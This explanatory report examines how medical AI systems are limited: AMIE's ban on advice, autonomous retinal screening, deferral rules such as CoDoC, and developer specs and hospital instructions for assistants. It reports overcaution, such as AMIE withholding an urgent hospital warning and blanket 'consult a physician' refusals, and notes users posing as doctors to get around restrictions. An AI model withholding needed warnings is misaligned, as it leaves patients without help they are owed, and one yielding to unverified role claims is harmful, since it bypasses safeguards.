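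Withholding advice is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as advice. In one simulated consultation, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. In another, a nurse practitioner explained the term "complete mole" to a patient who had read it in her own pathology report after a miscarriage. Raters did not class either statement as definite advice. A stricter rule would have left the second patient without an explanation of a frightening phrase.

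### When the symptom is urgent

Suppose that on Sunday evening the woman's chest tightness has lasted 40 minutes, she is sweating and the pain is spreading to her left arm. She may be having a heart attack. Under a literal reading of the definition, AMIE must not tell her to call an ambulance, because that is a recommendation based on her symptoms. A physician who reads the note on Monday may be too late to help her.

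In one simulated case, an actor playing a 47-year-old woman with stomach pain mentioned near the end of the chat that she had twice vomited what looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. AMIE replied that this could be a sign of something significant and that she would receive instructions by email after a doctor had reviewed her case. In its note for the physician, AMIE described the vomit as a very strong indicator of bleeding and proposed an urgent examination of the stomach with a camera. But it didn't tell the patient when to go to a hospital, either in the chat or in its draft message to her. The reviewing physician added that she should go if the vomiting returned before her appointment, especially with blood or severe pain.

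The ban on advice explains only part of this failure, because the draft message was exempt from the ban and also lacked the warning. Raters found that both AMIE and the clinicians in the study often failed to recommend a higher level of care when a patient needed it, and reviewers often had to add that recommendation.

The ban needs an explicit exception for emergencies, and the system can use that exception without making a diagnosis. It should tell the woman with chest pain that her symptoms could be an emergency, that she should call 911 now, and that she should not drive herself or wait for the physician's message. It should then end the interview and alert someone at the clinic. If she asks whether she is having a heart attack, it can truthfully reply that no one can tell from a chat.

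Such an exception will produce false alarms. If it covered all chest discomfort, it would send the woman with four months of unchanged symptoms to an emergency department on Sunday night. A call from a physician that evening might be enough for the patient who may be bleeding, but the reviewer's screen had no option for a call. Physicians who had used the screen asked for direct callbacks and a way to arrange emergency care.

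### The simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested guarded AMIE in 60 scenarios. Physician assistants usually practice under some physician supervision, but UK government guidance expects them to handle certain conditions independently. Half of the scenarios involved these conditions, and half involved others. Actors played each patient in three text chats, one with AMIE, one with a primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

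Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without being told whether AMIE or a clinician had done the interview, although AMIE's much longer notes may have revealed which it was. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

| Result | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations rated free of individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
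| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

A Google model scored the diagnoses and next steps against each scenario's answer key. AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning-sign questions that the scenario writers considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Good clinicians would not normally ask all of them.

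Although a high share of messages were sent, reviewers reported clinically significant edits to the plan in 50% of AMIE's cases and to the patient message in 36.7%. The percentages imply that editing improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. It improved the physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. Giving reviewers the final decision helped the weaker drafts and harmed the better ones, as in the invented clinic with 1,000 cases.

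Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of this pattern may be regression toward the mean, since AMIE's diagnoses started with higher ratings. Ratings of diagnoses also miss useful edits such as the warning about bleeding. Reviewers improved AMIE's follow-up recommendations and generally corrected details it had made up or recalled incorrectly. In one note, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

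Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as physicians in an earlier Google study took to conduct a full consultation by text. The time saved might be smaller compared with an ordinary visit, because interviewing a patient by typing is slow. Reviewers spent slightly longer on AMIE's cases than on the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. Those interviewed afterward found the editing mentally demanding.

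### Whether the comparison was fair

The clinicians were at a disadvantage because Google had built AMIE for this task, while they had no specific training in simulated text consultations or in withholding advice. Physicians are often taught to link their questions to possible diagnoses, and they are used to telling patients what they think. Having to hide their conclusions may have made their reasoning worse, but the study did not test this. One physician broke the study's rule by telling a patient that blood work was on its way before the reviewer had approved it, though this would be normal in a clinic.

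The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on most measures. They had more years of experience, and nursing education puts more weight on taking a full history, so the format may have suited them better. The result is not good evidence that they diagnose better in ordinary practice.

A text chat also favors software that can write a long, sympathetic reply in seconds, which may be why the actors preferred AMIE. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors, who warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' ability. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that AMIE can usually withhold advice and still collect enough information for a physician to act on, since raters judged the information insufficient in only 6.7% of its cases.

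A fairer test would train the clinicians for the task or let them work as they normally do. Google DeepMind has since tested an "AI co-clinician" that talks to patients by voice and video, with a second module that keeps it within safe limits. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, experienced physicians did better than it in 120 simulated visits, particularly at identifying critical warning signs. AMIE's lead on warning signs may therefore have depended on the text format and the ban on advice.

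### Real patients with a physician watching

In Google's first study of AMIE in a clinic, AMIE could suggest diagnoses, but a physician watched every conversation live. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 of them completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE presented possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with their clinician, who received the conversation and a summary.

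The supervising physician watched the chat through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterward the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers paused the study after ten patients to check that this supervision was working.

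No supervisor had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors commented three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation. The version of the study later published in *The Lancet* reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

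There were no stops in 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. None was sent to emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would respond properly to the woman with 40 minutes of chest pain. Brodeur and colleagues say AMIE has been trained to recommend emergency care, but acknowledge that whether it can do so safely with real patients is untested.

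The results give some support to withholding diagnoses until a physician has reviewed them. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of the 98 cases analyzed, but its top diagnosis was right in only 56%. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician rated a chat as somewhat harmful because AMIE's mention of lymphoma might have made the patient anxious. But clinicians said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared and with a clearer understanding of their concerns.

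Live supervision is hard to justify outside research, because it occupies a physician for the whole chat before the patient has seen their own clinician. Brodeur and colleagues expect further studies to identify cases that need less supervision, and Utah's prescribing pilots are already removing prior review in phases. Reviewing cases after the chat takes less time, but someone has to do it promptly. In the Boston study, clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits and said that in 16 they had not had a chance to read AMIE's report beforehand. Those patients still had their appointments, but under the guarded design, a patient would get no advice if nobody read their case.

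## Screening systems that decide which cases to hand over

Guarded AMIE spares a physician the interview, but a physician still has to read every case. A screening system could save clinicians more time, because most people screened are healthy, and if the system cleared them reliably, clinicians would have to review only the rest. This requires a limit on what the system may decide alone. The maker and the regulator can set the limit in advance by specifying the patients, the equipment and the possible results. Or developers can train software to set it, using past cases that show where the system and the clinicians each made mistakes.

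### An eye test with a fixed scope

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The FDA authorized it on April 11, 2018. According to The Hospitalist, it was the first device the agency authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or result.

FDA's summary of the decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reprints, limits the test to adults who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The photographs must come from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The software looks only for "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling in the central retina.

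Clinic staff photograph each eye twice. One algorithm checks that the pictures are sharp and show the right areas, and another looks for bleeding and other signs of disease. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software either detects more than mild retinopathy and recommends referring the patient to an eye care professional, or gives a negative result and recommends screening again in 12 months. If the software cannot produce a result even after the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops, FDA says an eye care provider should examine the patient.

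The FDA also tells physicians to review the result and advise the patient about any referral. The physician still relays the system's decision to the patient but does not interpret the images, which many primary care physicians would not feel able to do.

### The trial behind the authorization

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites and could analyze results for 819. The system's operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scans of the same eyes. Graders at a specialist reading center used these to decide who had diabetic eye disease, without seeing the system's results.

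The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it detected, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it cleared, was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7). Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its 85% sensitivity target. The estimate is above 85%, but its confidence interval extends below that, and the formal test was against 75%.

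By these counts, about 4% of the patients with a negative result had the disease, and 27% of those with a positive result did not. Most of the missed cases were less urgent. Graders found sight-threatening disease in the photographs of 38 patients, and the system detected 37 of them.

The findings also support FDA's rule for patients without a result. The system could not get good enough images of 33 patients, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that treated a missing result as negative would have sent those ten home.

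The software tests only for retinopathy, whereas an eye doctor examining the same patients might have noticed other diseases. It gave negative results to six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Missing these signs is not a fault in a retinopathy test, and FDA warns that people with diabetes still need screening for glaucoma. But a patient who hears "negative" may conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip that screening.

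The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, so its accuracy figures do not apply to patients who seek care because they have trouble seeing. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

### Use and liability since 2018

Autonomy matters here mainly because it could bring the test to people who don't see an eye doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues say that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. The United States introduced a billing code for autonomous retinal screening in 2021, but an analysis covering 2019 to 2023 found that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal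 care*, the maker has reported that over 1,000 clinics have its system.

Trials of autonomous retinal screening suggest that giving patients an immediate result helps them complete screening and attend referral appointments. In the ACCESS trial, immediate results raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomly assigned 275 patients who needed a referral either to hear the AI's result at once or to wait for a person to grade their images. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Even with an immediate result, almost half of the patients did not attend.

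*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* also reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, instead of leaving it with clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. A fixed scope makes this affordable because the company knows which patients and camera are involved and roughly how often the software will be wrong. The mistakes of an assistant that answers any medical question would be much harder to price. The arrangement also makes sense for patients, because making physicians liable would not help them catch the software's errors if they cannot read retinal photographs. However, a contract does not settle how a court would treat the physician.

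The limits change slowly. FDA cleared version 2.3 in June 2022 for the same kind of patient and the same camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the maker ran at eight primary care sites in 2023 so that a successor system could use a cheaper handheld camera that covers less of the retina. The 2018 authorization also required the company to define in advance how large a change to the algorithm would need another FDA submission. These limits are cumbersome, but anyone at the clinic can spot a violation, such as the wrong camera model or a patient who already has a diagnosis.

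### Learning when to defer

A fixed scope treats every permitted patient alike, although the software will be more reliable for some than for others. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that set the limit case by case. The underlying rule is to hand over case x when

E[system's loss | x] > E[clinician's loss | x] + c

Here "loss" measures the harm from a wrong decision, and E[… | x] is the average loss in cases that look like x. The last term, c, is the cost of having a clinician review the case, in the same units as the harm. The rule compares the system with the clinician, so an unsure system should still keep a case if the clinician would probably do worse.

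Developers can train a model to follow this rule without first modeling how clinicians behave. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotic prescribing by treating "defer" as an option alongside the drugs. When the model defers, it receives the reward that the doctor's actual choice earned, plus a bonus. Raising the bonus makes the model defer more often, the opposite effect to raising c. The trained model tended to make the decision itself where doctors had done worst and to defer where they had chosen well.

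Systems can also differ in what they give the clinician with the case. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model that hands over uncertain cases with a text giving the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. This could save the clinician time, but it could also influence their judgment in the cases where the model is least reliable.

### Handing over 300 cases in 1,000

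Suppose a screening system classifies 700 of 1,000 cases with high confidence and the other 300 with low confidence. It errs in 2% of the high-confidence cases and 20% of the low-confidence ones. A clinician errs in 6% of each group.

| Who decides | Errors in 700 confident cases | Errors in 300 unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 14 | 60 | 74 |
| Clinician alone | 42 | 18 | 60 |
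| System keeps confident cases, clinician takes unsure ones | 14 | 18 | 32 |

Handing over the cases the system is unsure about cuts errors to 32, about half as many as the clinician would make alone, and the clinician reviews 300 cases instead of 1,000. Each handover prevents 0.14 errors on average, or about one error per seven reviews. By the rule, handing over is worthwhile if the burden of a review is less than 0.14 times the harm of an error. The system should keep the cases it is confident about even if review were no burden, because the clinician would make more mistakes on them than the system would.

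This large gain depends on the clinician finding the system's hard cases no harder than the rest. In practice, a blurred image or an unusual form of the disease is likely to be hard for both. Suppose the clinician working alone still makes 60 errors, but 45 are in the cases where the system is unsure (an error rate of 15%) and 15 are in the rest (about 2%). With handover, the system makes 14 errors in the cases it keeps and the clinician makes 45 in the cases handed over, for a total of 59.

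The combination is now barely more accurate than the clinician alone, although it still makes 15 fewer errors than the system alone and leaves the clinician 700 fewer cases to review. A clinic that wanted to save time might accept that result, but one that adopted the system to protect patients would have avoided only one error in 1,000 cases, a difference it could never detect in its own records. The system and the clinician each had the same average accuracy in both versions, so those averages cannot be used to predict whether handover will help.

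Some medical tasks seem to suit this division of labor. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at identifying cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at identifying early scarring. Combining the model with radiologists reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

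### How CoDoC sets the limit

Google researchers built the best-known medical example, Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC). *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version, and the researchers published CoDoC in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC is a small program that runs on top of an existing diagnostic system without altering it, so a hospital could in principle add it to a product whose inner workings are hidden.

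Developers train CoDoC on past cases for which they know the diagnostic system's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC estimates how often the system and the clinician were right at each level of the score. It smooths these estimates because a small set of cases may contain only a few dozen cancers. It then identifies the range of scores in which the clinician did better and hands new cases in this range to the clinician. A setting determines how much weight missed cancers get relative to false alarms.

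A clinician who receives one of these cases diagnoses it without the diagnostic system's advice. This removes the risk that wrong advice will sway them, which the experiments with planted errors showed to be serious, but they also can't benefit from good advice.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past records. One set contained mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each image and a third may settle disagreements. On these mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and it would have cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial tuberculosis screening systems.

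CoDoC did not help the other two systems, which were the most accurate and much better than the radiologists. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, and let it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores, but it still barely improved on the two systems. No rule based on the two systems' confidence scores could have found many cases that were better handed to a radiologist. A hospital could run this check on its own records before paying for a handover system.

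The radiologists in these tests had made their decisions years earlier, without knowing that a program would later select some of them, so the tests could not show how radiologists would perform if a program sent them only the difficult cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the tests as "hypothetical medical settings". Hospitals rarely use handover systems of this kind, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* attributes this partly to established clinical routines and clinicians' lack of time for complicated exchanges with software.

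### MASAI kept a radiologist on every mammogram

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Its AI sorted mammograms by risk and helped radiologists read them, but at least one radiologist still read every image.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level.

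| Risk score | Who read the mammogram | Other AI support |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist | The score |
| 8–9 | One radiologist | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% of examinations | Two radiologists | As above, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but did not see the marks until they had finished their own reading. This resembles having a physician commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The trial also had a safe default, since 342 examinations that the software failed to analyze went to two radiologists as usual.

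AI-supported screening found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the standard group. It needed 44.2% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was almost identical. Some of the additional cancers had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, and so more likely to progress, but a few might never have harmed the woman.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening is not conclusive. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval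 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and narrowly did so. The difference between the groups is small enough that it could easily be due to chance, though ecancer reported it as a 12% reduction. The evidence of better detection is firmer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The MASAI trial shows that software can safely help decide how much attention radiologists give each mammogram, at least in a Swedish screening program with experienced readers. Eleven of the sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The trial is much weaker evidence for learning to defer, because its software, Transpara, was not trained to predict when a radiologist would do better. A high score meant that cancer was likely, not that the software's assessment was uncertain. The trial also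 tested the software's sorting of mammograms together with its marks on them, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

The design reduced the workload by having one radiologist, instead of two, read most women's mammograms. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same design would save no readings and would add some for high-risk cases. To reduce the workload, an American program would have to leave some mammograms unread by any radiologist.

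Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested an AI screening strategy in a trial of 31,301 women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the strategy classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. This reduced the workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women recalled for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. According to the Institut national du cancer, every woman also received standard double reading, so radiologists still read the images that the AI strategy dismissed, and the trial could measure the strategy's accuracy without exposing women to its misses.

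### What breaks the handover rule

A handover rule depends on estimates of the system's error rate and the clinician's, and either estimate can become wrong after a clinic starts using the rule. In the invented clinic, suppose the 1,000 cases now come from a different population, and the system errs in 10% of the cases it is confident about instead of 2%. It makes 70 errors in those cases and the clinician makes 18 in the others, for a total of 88, compared with the 60 the clinician would have made alone. The clinic would not notice this in its daily work, because the system still hands over the same number of cases.

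Dvijotham and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they applied a mammography system to a US population it had not been trained on, and its accuracy dropped. CoDoC made up for the loss and did better than both the system and the radiologists, but only after the researchers had retrained the handover rule on local cases. They trained and adjusted it using local records of 8,783 examinations and 139 cancers. A small hospital would take years to collect that many, and it would also have to wait to learn which women had cancer. For the English data, the researchers used 39 months of follow-up.

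Clinicians' skill can also change. CoDoC improved the sensitivity, specificity or both of every English radiologist whose decisions it had not trained on, which offers some reassurance about differences between individuals. But those radiologists had been reading ordinary mixtures of cases. Clinicians who see only cases that are difficult for a program may get better at them with practice, or they may tire and lose their sense of what a normal image looks like. The drop in detection among Polish doctors after AI arrived in colonoscopy is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. If the invented clinician's error rate in the unsure cases rose from 6% to 25%, the clinician would make 75 errors in those cases, compared with the system's 60.

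The better decision-maker can change during a single patient's case. *DoC* (2026) compared a system with an emergency clinician as each read transcripts of 60 simulated emergency conversations a little at a time. "Deferring" in this study meant waiting for more information before naming a diagnosis. After 30% of the conversation, the system was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. By the end, the clinician was right in 90.0% and the system in 80.0%. The study tested only one clinician, so the exact figures mean little, but a rule trained on complete records could still misjudge who should decide early on.

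Overconfident scores cause a different failure, because the system rates hard cases as easy and keeps them. Suppose the system gives high confidence scores to half of the 300 unsure cases but still errs in 20% of that half. It now makes 44 errors in the cases it keeps, the clinician makes 9 in the others, and the total rises from 32 to 53. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, found an extreme case in a model that predicted from medical records whether patients had other illnesses. The model's measured uncertainty was zero for 86% of patients. A rule that handed over the most uncertain patients could therefore hand over at most 14%, and it barely improved the results.

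Training on actual mistakes can correct some overconfidence. If a system gives 99% certainty to answers that are right only 80% of the time, a method like CoDoC can learn to hand those cases over. But it cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones when both get the same score, as must have happened for many of those patients. Liu and colleagues' method adds a measure of uncertainty to what the handover program learns from. In the version published in 2022, it detected fluid around the lungs as accurately as ordinary learning to defer, while handing over 36% of patients instead of 69%.

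The cases a system keeps are the hardest to monitor because no clinician sees them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes this point about autonomous eye tests, which gain speed and reach but lose the continual feedback that clinicians' readings would provide. A clinic could restore some of that feedback by having a clinician read a random tenth of the confident cases without seeing the system's answer. In the invented clinic, this would add 70 reviews for every 1,000 cases. If the system still erred in 2% of confident cases, those reviews would include one or two of its errors. If the rate had risen to 10%, they would include about seven. The clinician would miss some of these errors, and a smaller rise could go unnoticed for months.

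## Instructions to general-purpose assistants about clinicians

The retinal test has narrow limits because it reads one kind of photograph and returns one of a few results. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will attempt almost any question, so their limits depend largely on written instructions. The developer publishes a description of how its models should behave and a policy on what customers may do with them. A hospital that deploys a model adds its own instructions, and the user may claim a role, such as night nurse.

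### What the developers publish

OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's own messages to the model, instructions from the developer who built the product, the user's requests, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. A hospital that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model counts as the developer.

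A medical license does not affect a person's authority in this ranking. A cardiologist and a patient who type into the same assistant both have a user's authority. If a nurse quotes a physician's order, or the software retrieves it from the patient's record, the order ordinarily has no authority over the model, because OpenAI ranks quoted text and the output of other software at the bottom. The model should treat the order as information. This suits a safety check well, since the assistant can question the order without disobeying anyone.

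On medical topics, the Spec tells the model to inform people "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and to add a short disclaimer or suggest qualified help. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. A good reply explains that the typical cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists what can trigger it, and says when to see a doctor. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. In a similar example about buying shares, a bare refusal also counts as a violation.

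Neither the rule nor its examples cover users who are licensed professionals, so read literally, the rule has the assistant advise a pharmacist to consult a licensed professional. A hospital can switch the rule off because it is a developer-level default. A nurse who writes "I'm a nurse, skip the disclaimer" cannot, because users rank below developers, although the claim may affect what counts as appropriate help. OpenAI revised the Spec on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version has a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification matters for clinicians because their questions may assume that a mistaken order is correct.

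Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses roles more directly. It allows Claude more latitude with someone who asks about maximum doses if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, but warns that people sometimes pose as professionals to get around restrictions. It largely leaves Claude to judge the evidence, and a sentence in a chat is weak evidence of a license. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the model "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. A hospital can confirm roles more easily because its login system already records who is a nurse and who is a pharmacist.

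Someone's stated role can be a good reason to give them more information but is a poor reason to change an assessment, because whether a dose is too high for a patient doesn't depend on who is asking.

Usage policies set rules for customers rather than describing how the model behaves. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". After an update on October 29, 2025, rumors spread that ChatGPT would stop discussing medicine. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed. The clause does not define "appropriate involvement". A pharmacist who reads every answer would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether one who audits fifty answers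 a month would.

Anthropic's usage policy is more specific and requires a qualified professional to review a product's medical guidance before it reaches people. Anthropic has said that this requirement covers consumer products and not interactions between businesses, so a tool that only hospital staff use appears to fall outside it. Both companies launched healthcare products in January 2026, and OpenAI says that its consumer version, ChatGPT Health, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The general policies leave the hospital to make most of the practical decisions about an assistant on a ward, including which orders it should question, whom the nurse should call, and what happens if nobody answers.

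### A specimen instruction for a hospital

The Model Spec has included a principle for systems that take actions since September 2025. Such a system should stay within a scope agreed with the user, much as a consultant works under a contract. In a hospital that is not enough, because a nurse could agree to let the assistant change a dose that the nurse has no authority to change. The hospital therefore has to set the scope itself. An instruction for a medication assistant might read:

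> You help nurses, pharmacists and prescribers check medication orders for adult inpatients. Take each user's role from the hospital login, not from what they type. You may look up doses, interactions and monitoring in the hospital formulary, compare an order with the patient's record, calculate doses and show the working, draft messages to a pharmacist or prescriber, and answer reference questions directly. Leave it to the pharmacist to verify an order for dispensing or substitute one product for another, and to the prescriber to start or stop a drug or change its dose, route or frequency. Object if a dose exceeds the formulary maximum, is at least three times the patient's previous dose with no documented reason, or conflicts with an allergy or recent test result. Put the problem and the numbers in your first sentence. Change your assessment only in response to new clinical information,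 never because of the seniority of the person who wrote the order. If you object to a dose that is due within an hour, tell the nurse to hold it and call the prescriber and the duty pharmacist now. If neither answers within ten minutes, or the prescriber confirms the order without resolving the problem, tell the nurse to call the charge nurse. If the patient has already had the dose, tell the nurse to check the patient and call for urgent medical review. If you cannot see the record or the formulary, say so before giving any answer about this patient.

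The eight-part framework by Safavi-Naini and colleagues also includes the condition, phase of care and provider role a system is for. The specimen names the users and the setting but covers every condition an adult inpatient might have, so a hospital would have to test a great deal before relying on it. The threshold of three times the previous dose is a guess. It would miss a doubled dose of a drug with a narrow safety margin, and a hospital pharmacist would want different limits for different drugs.

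### A nurse asks about a tenfold dose

The lisinopril patient is now in the hospital. At 8:40 a nurse writes that the doctor has ordered 100 mg for 9:00 and asks the assistant to confirm the dose. The record shows 10 mg a day for two years and no note explaining a change. The formulary maximum is 80 mg.

Under the specimen instruction, the assistant should reply that it cannot confirm the dose because 100 mg is ten times what the patient has been taking and above the maximum. It should tell the nurse to hold the 9:00 tablets and call the prescriber and the duty pharmacist, and offer a message giving both doses. It may add that an extra zero is a likely explanation, but it should not change the order to 10 mg, because the physician might have meant 20 mg or chosen the wrong drug.

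Two other replies might seem good but would not protect against the error. "Yes, the order is for 100 mg" is literally true, but a hurried nurse would take it as approval. "I can't give medical advice, so please consult a physician" sounds cautious, but it would leave the nurse unaware of what is wrong with the order. A general rule to send people to a licensed professional works badly when that professional made the mistake, as the physician who wrote this order did.

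If the nurse answers that the prescriber is a senior cardiologist who is never wrong, the assistant's objection stands, because this adds no clinical information. If the nurse reports instead that the patient takes 100 mg at home, that is new information, and the assistant should suggest checking the bottle, but the dose is still above the maximum. If the cardiologist repeats the order without explanation, the assistant should refer the nurse to the charge nurse, because it has no power to settle the disagreement.

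The instruction must also allow for unusual doses that are appropriate. A patient with advanced cancer who has taken morphine for months may need many times the usual starting dose, and an assistant that objected to every large dose would obstruct this patient's pain relief. If the record shows a gradual increase to that dose, the assistant should confirm that the order matches the record and mention any monitoring that is due.

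A hospital should not depend on a language model alone to catch an extra zero in a dose. Ordering software can block a lisinopril dose above 80 mg every time, while a model may fail to follow its instructions. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and may produce unintended behavior in new ones. The assistant is more useful for catching problems that are harder to write as fixed rules, such as a chart note that the patient fainted yesterday.

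### Limits that never reach the model

Organizations increasingly give assistants reusable instructions called skills. Each skill is a folder containing a main instruction file, often with reference documents and small programs. The assistant normally sees only a short description of each skill and reads the main file when a task seems to require it. A hospital might have one skill for checking doses and another for writing discharge summaries.

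In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a public library of 163 skills for research, maintained by the company K-Dense. They searched each skill's main file for wording likely to state what the skill must not be used for, then checked every match by hand. They found an explicit limit of this kind in 10 of the 163 files. A keyword search of headings found that 104 files had a section on when to use the skill. The gap is wide, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the two methods differ.

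The count covers one release of one company's library, from August 29, 2026, so it does not show how common limits are in skill files generally. It is also a lower bound, because the search could have missed unusual wording. Most of the 163 skills, such as those for drawing charts, have nothing to do with treating patients and have little need for a clause on prescribing. More relevantly, Kassis and colleagues could confirm a limit in 5 of the 9 skills for clinical, regulatory and translational research and 2 of the 6 for medical imaging, neuroscience and pathology, which is fewer than half of the two groups combined.

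One skill for clinical reports is a good example of how to write a limit. It marks its output as a draft not for clinical use and instructs the assistant to stop if the facts lack a source or no qualified person is available to review them. Other limits appear only in the library's general introduction, which describes the imaging skills as being for research only. An assistant does not load that introduction when it uses a skill, so a hospital that installed a single imaging skill could get the procedure without K-Dense's published warning.

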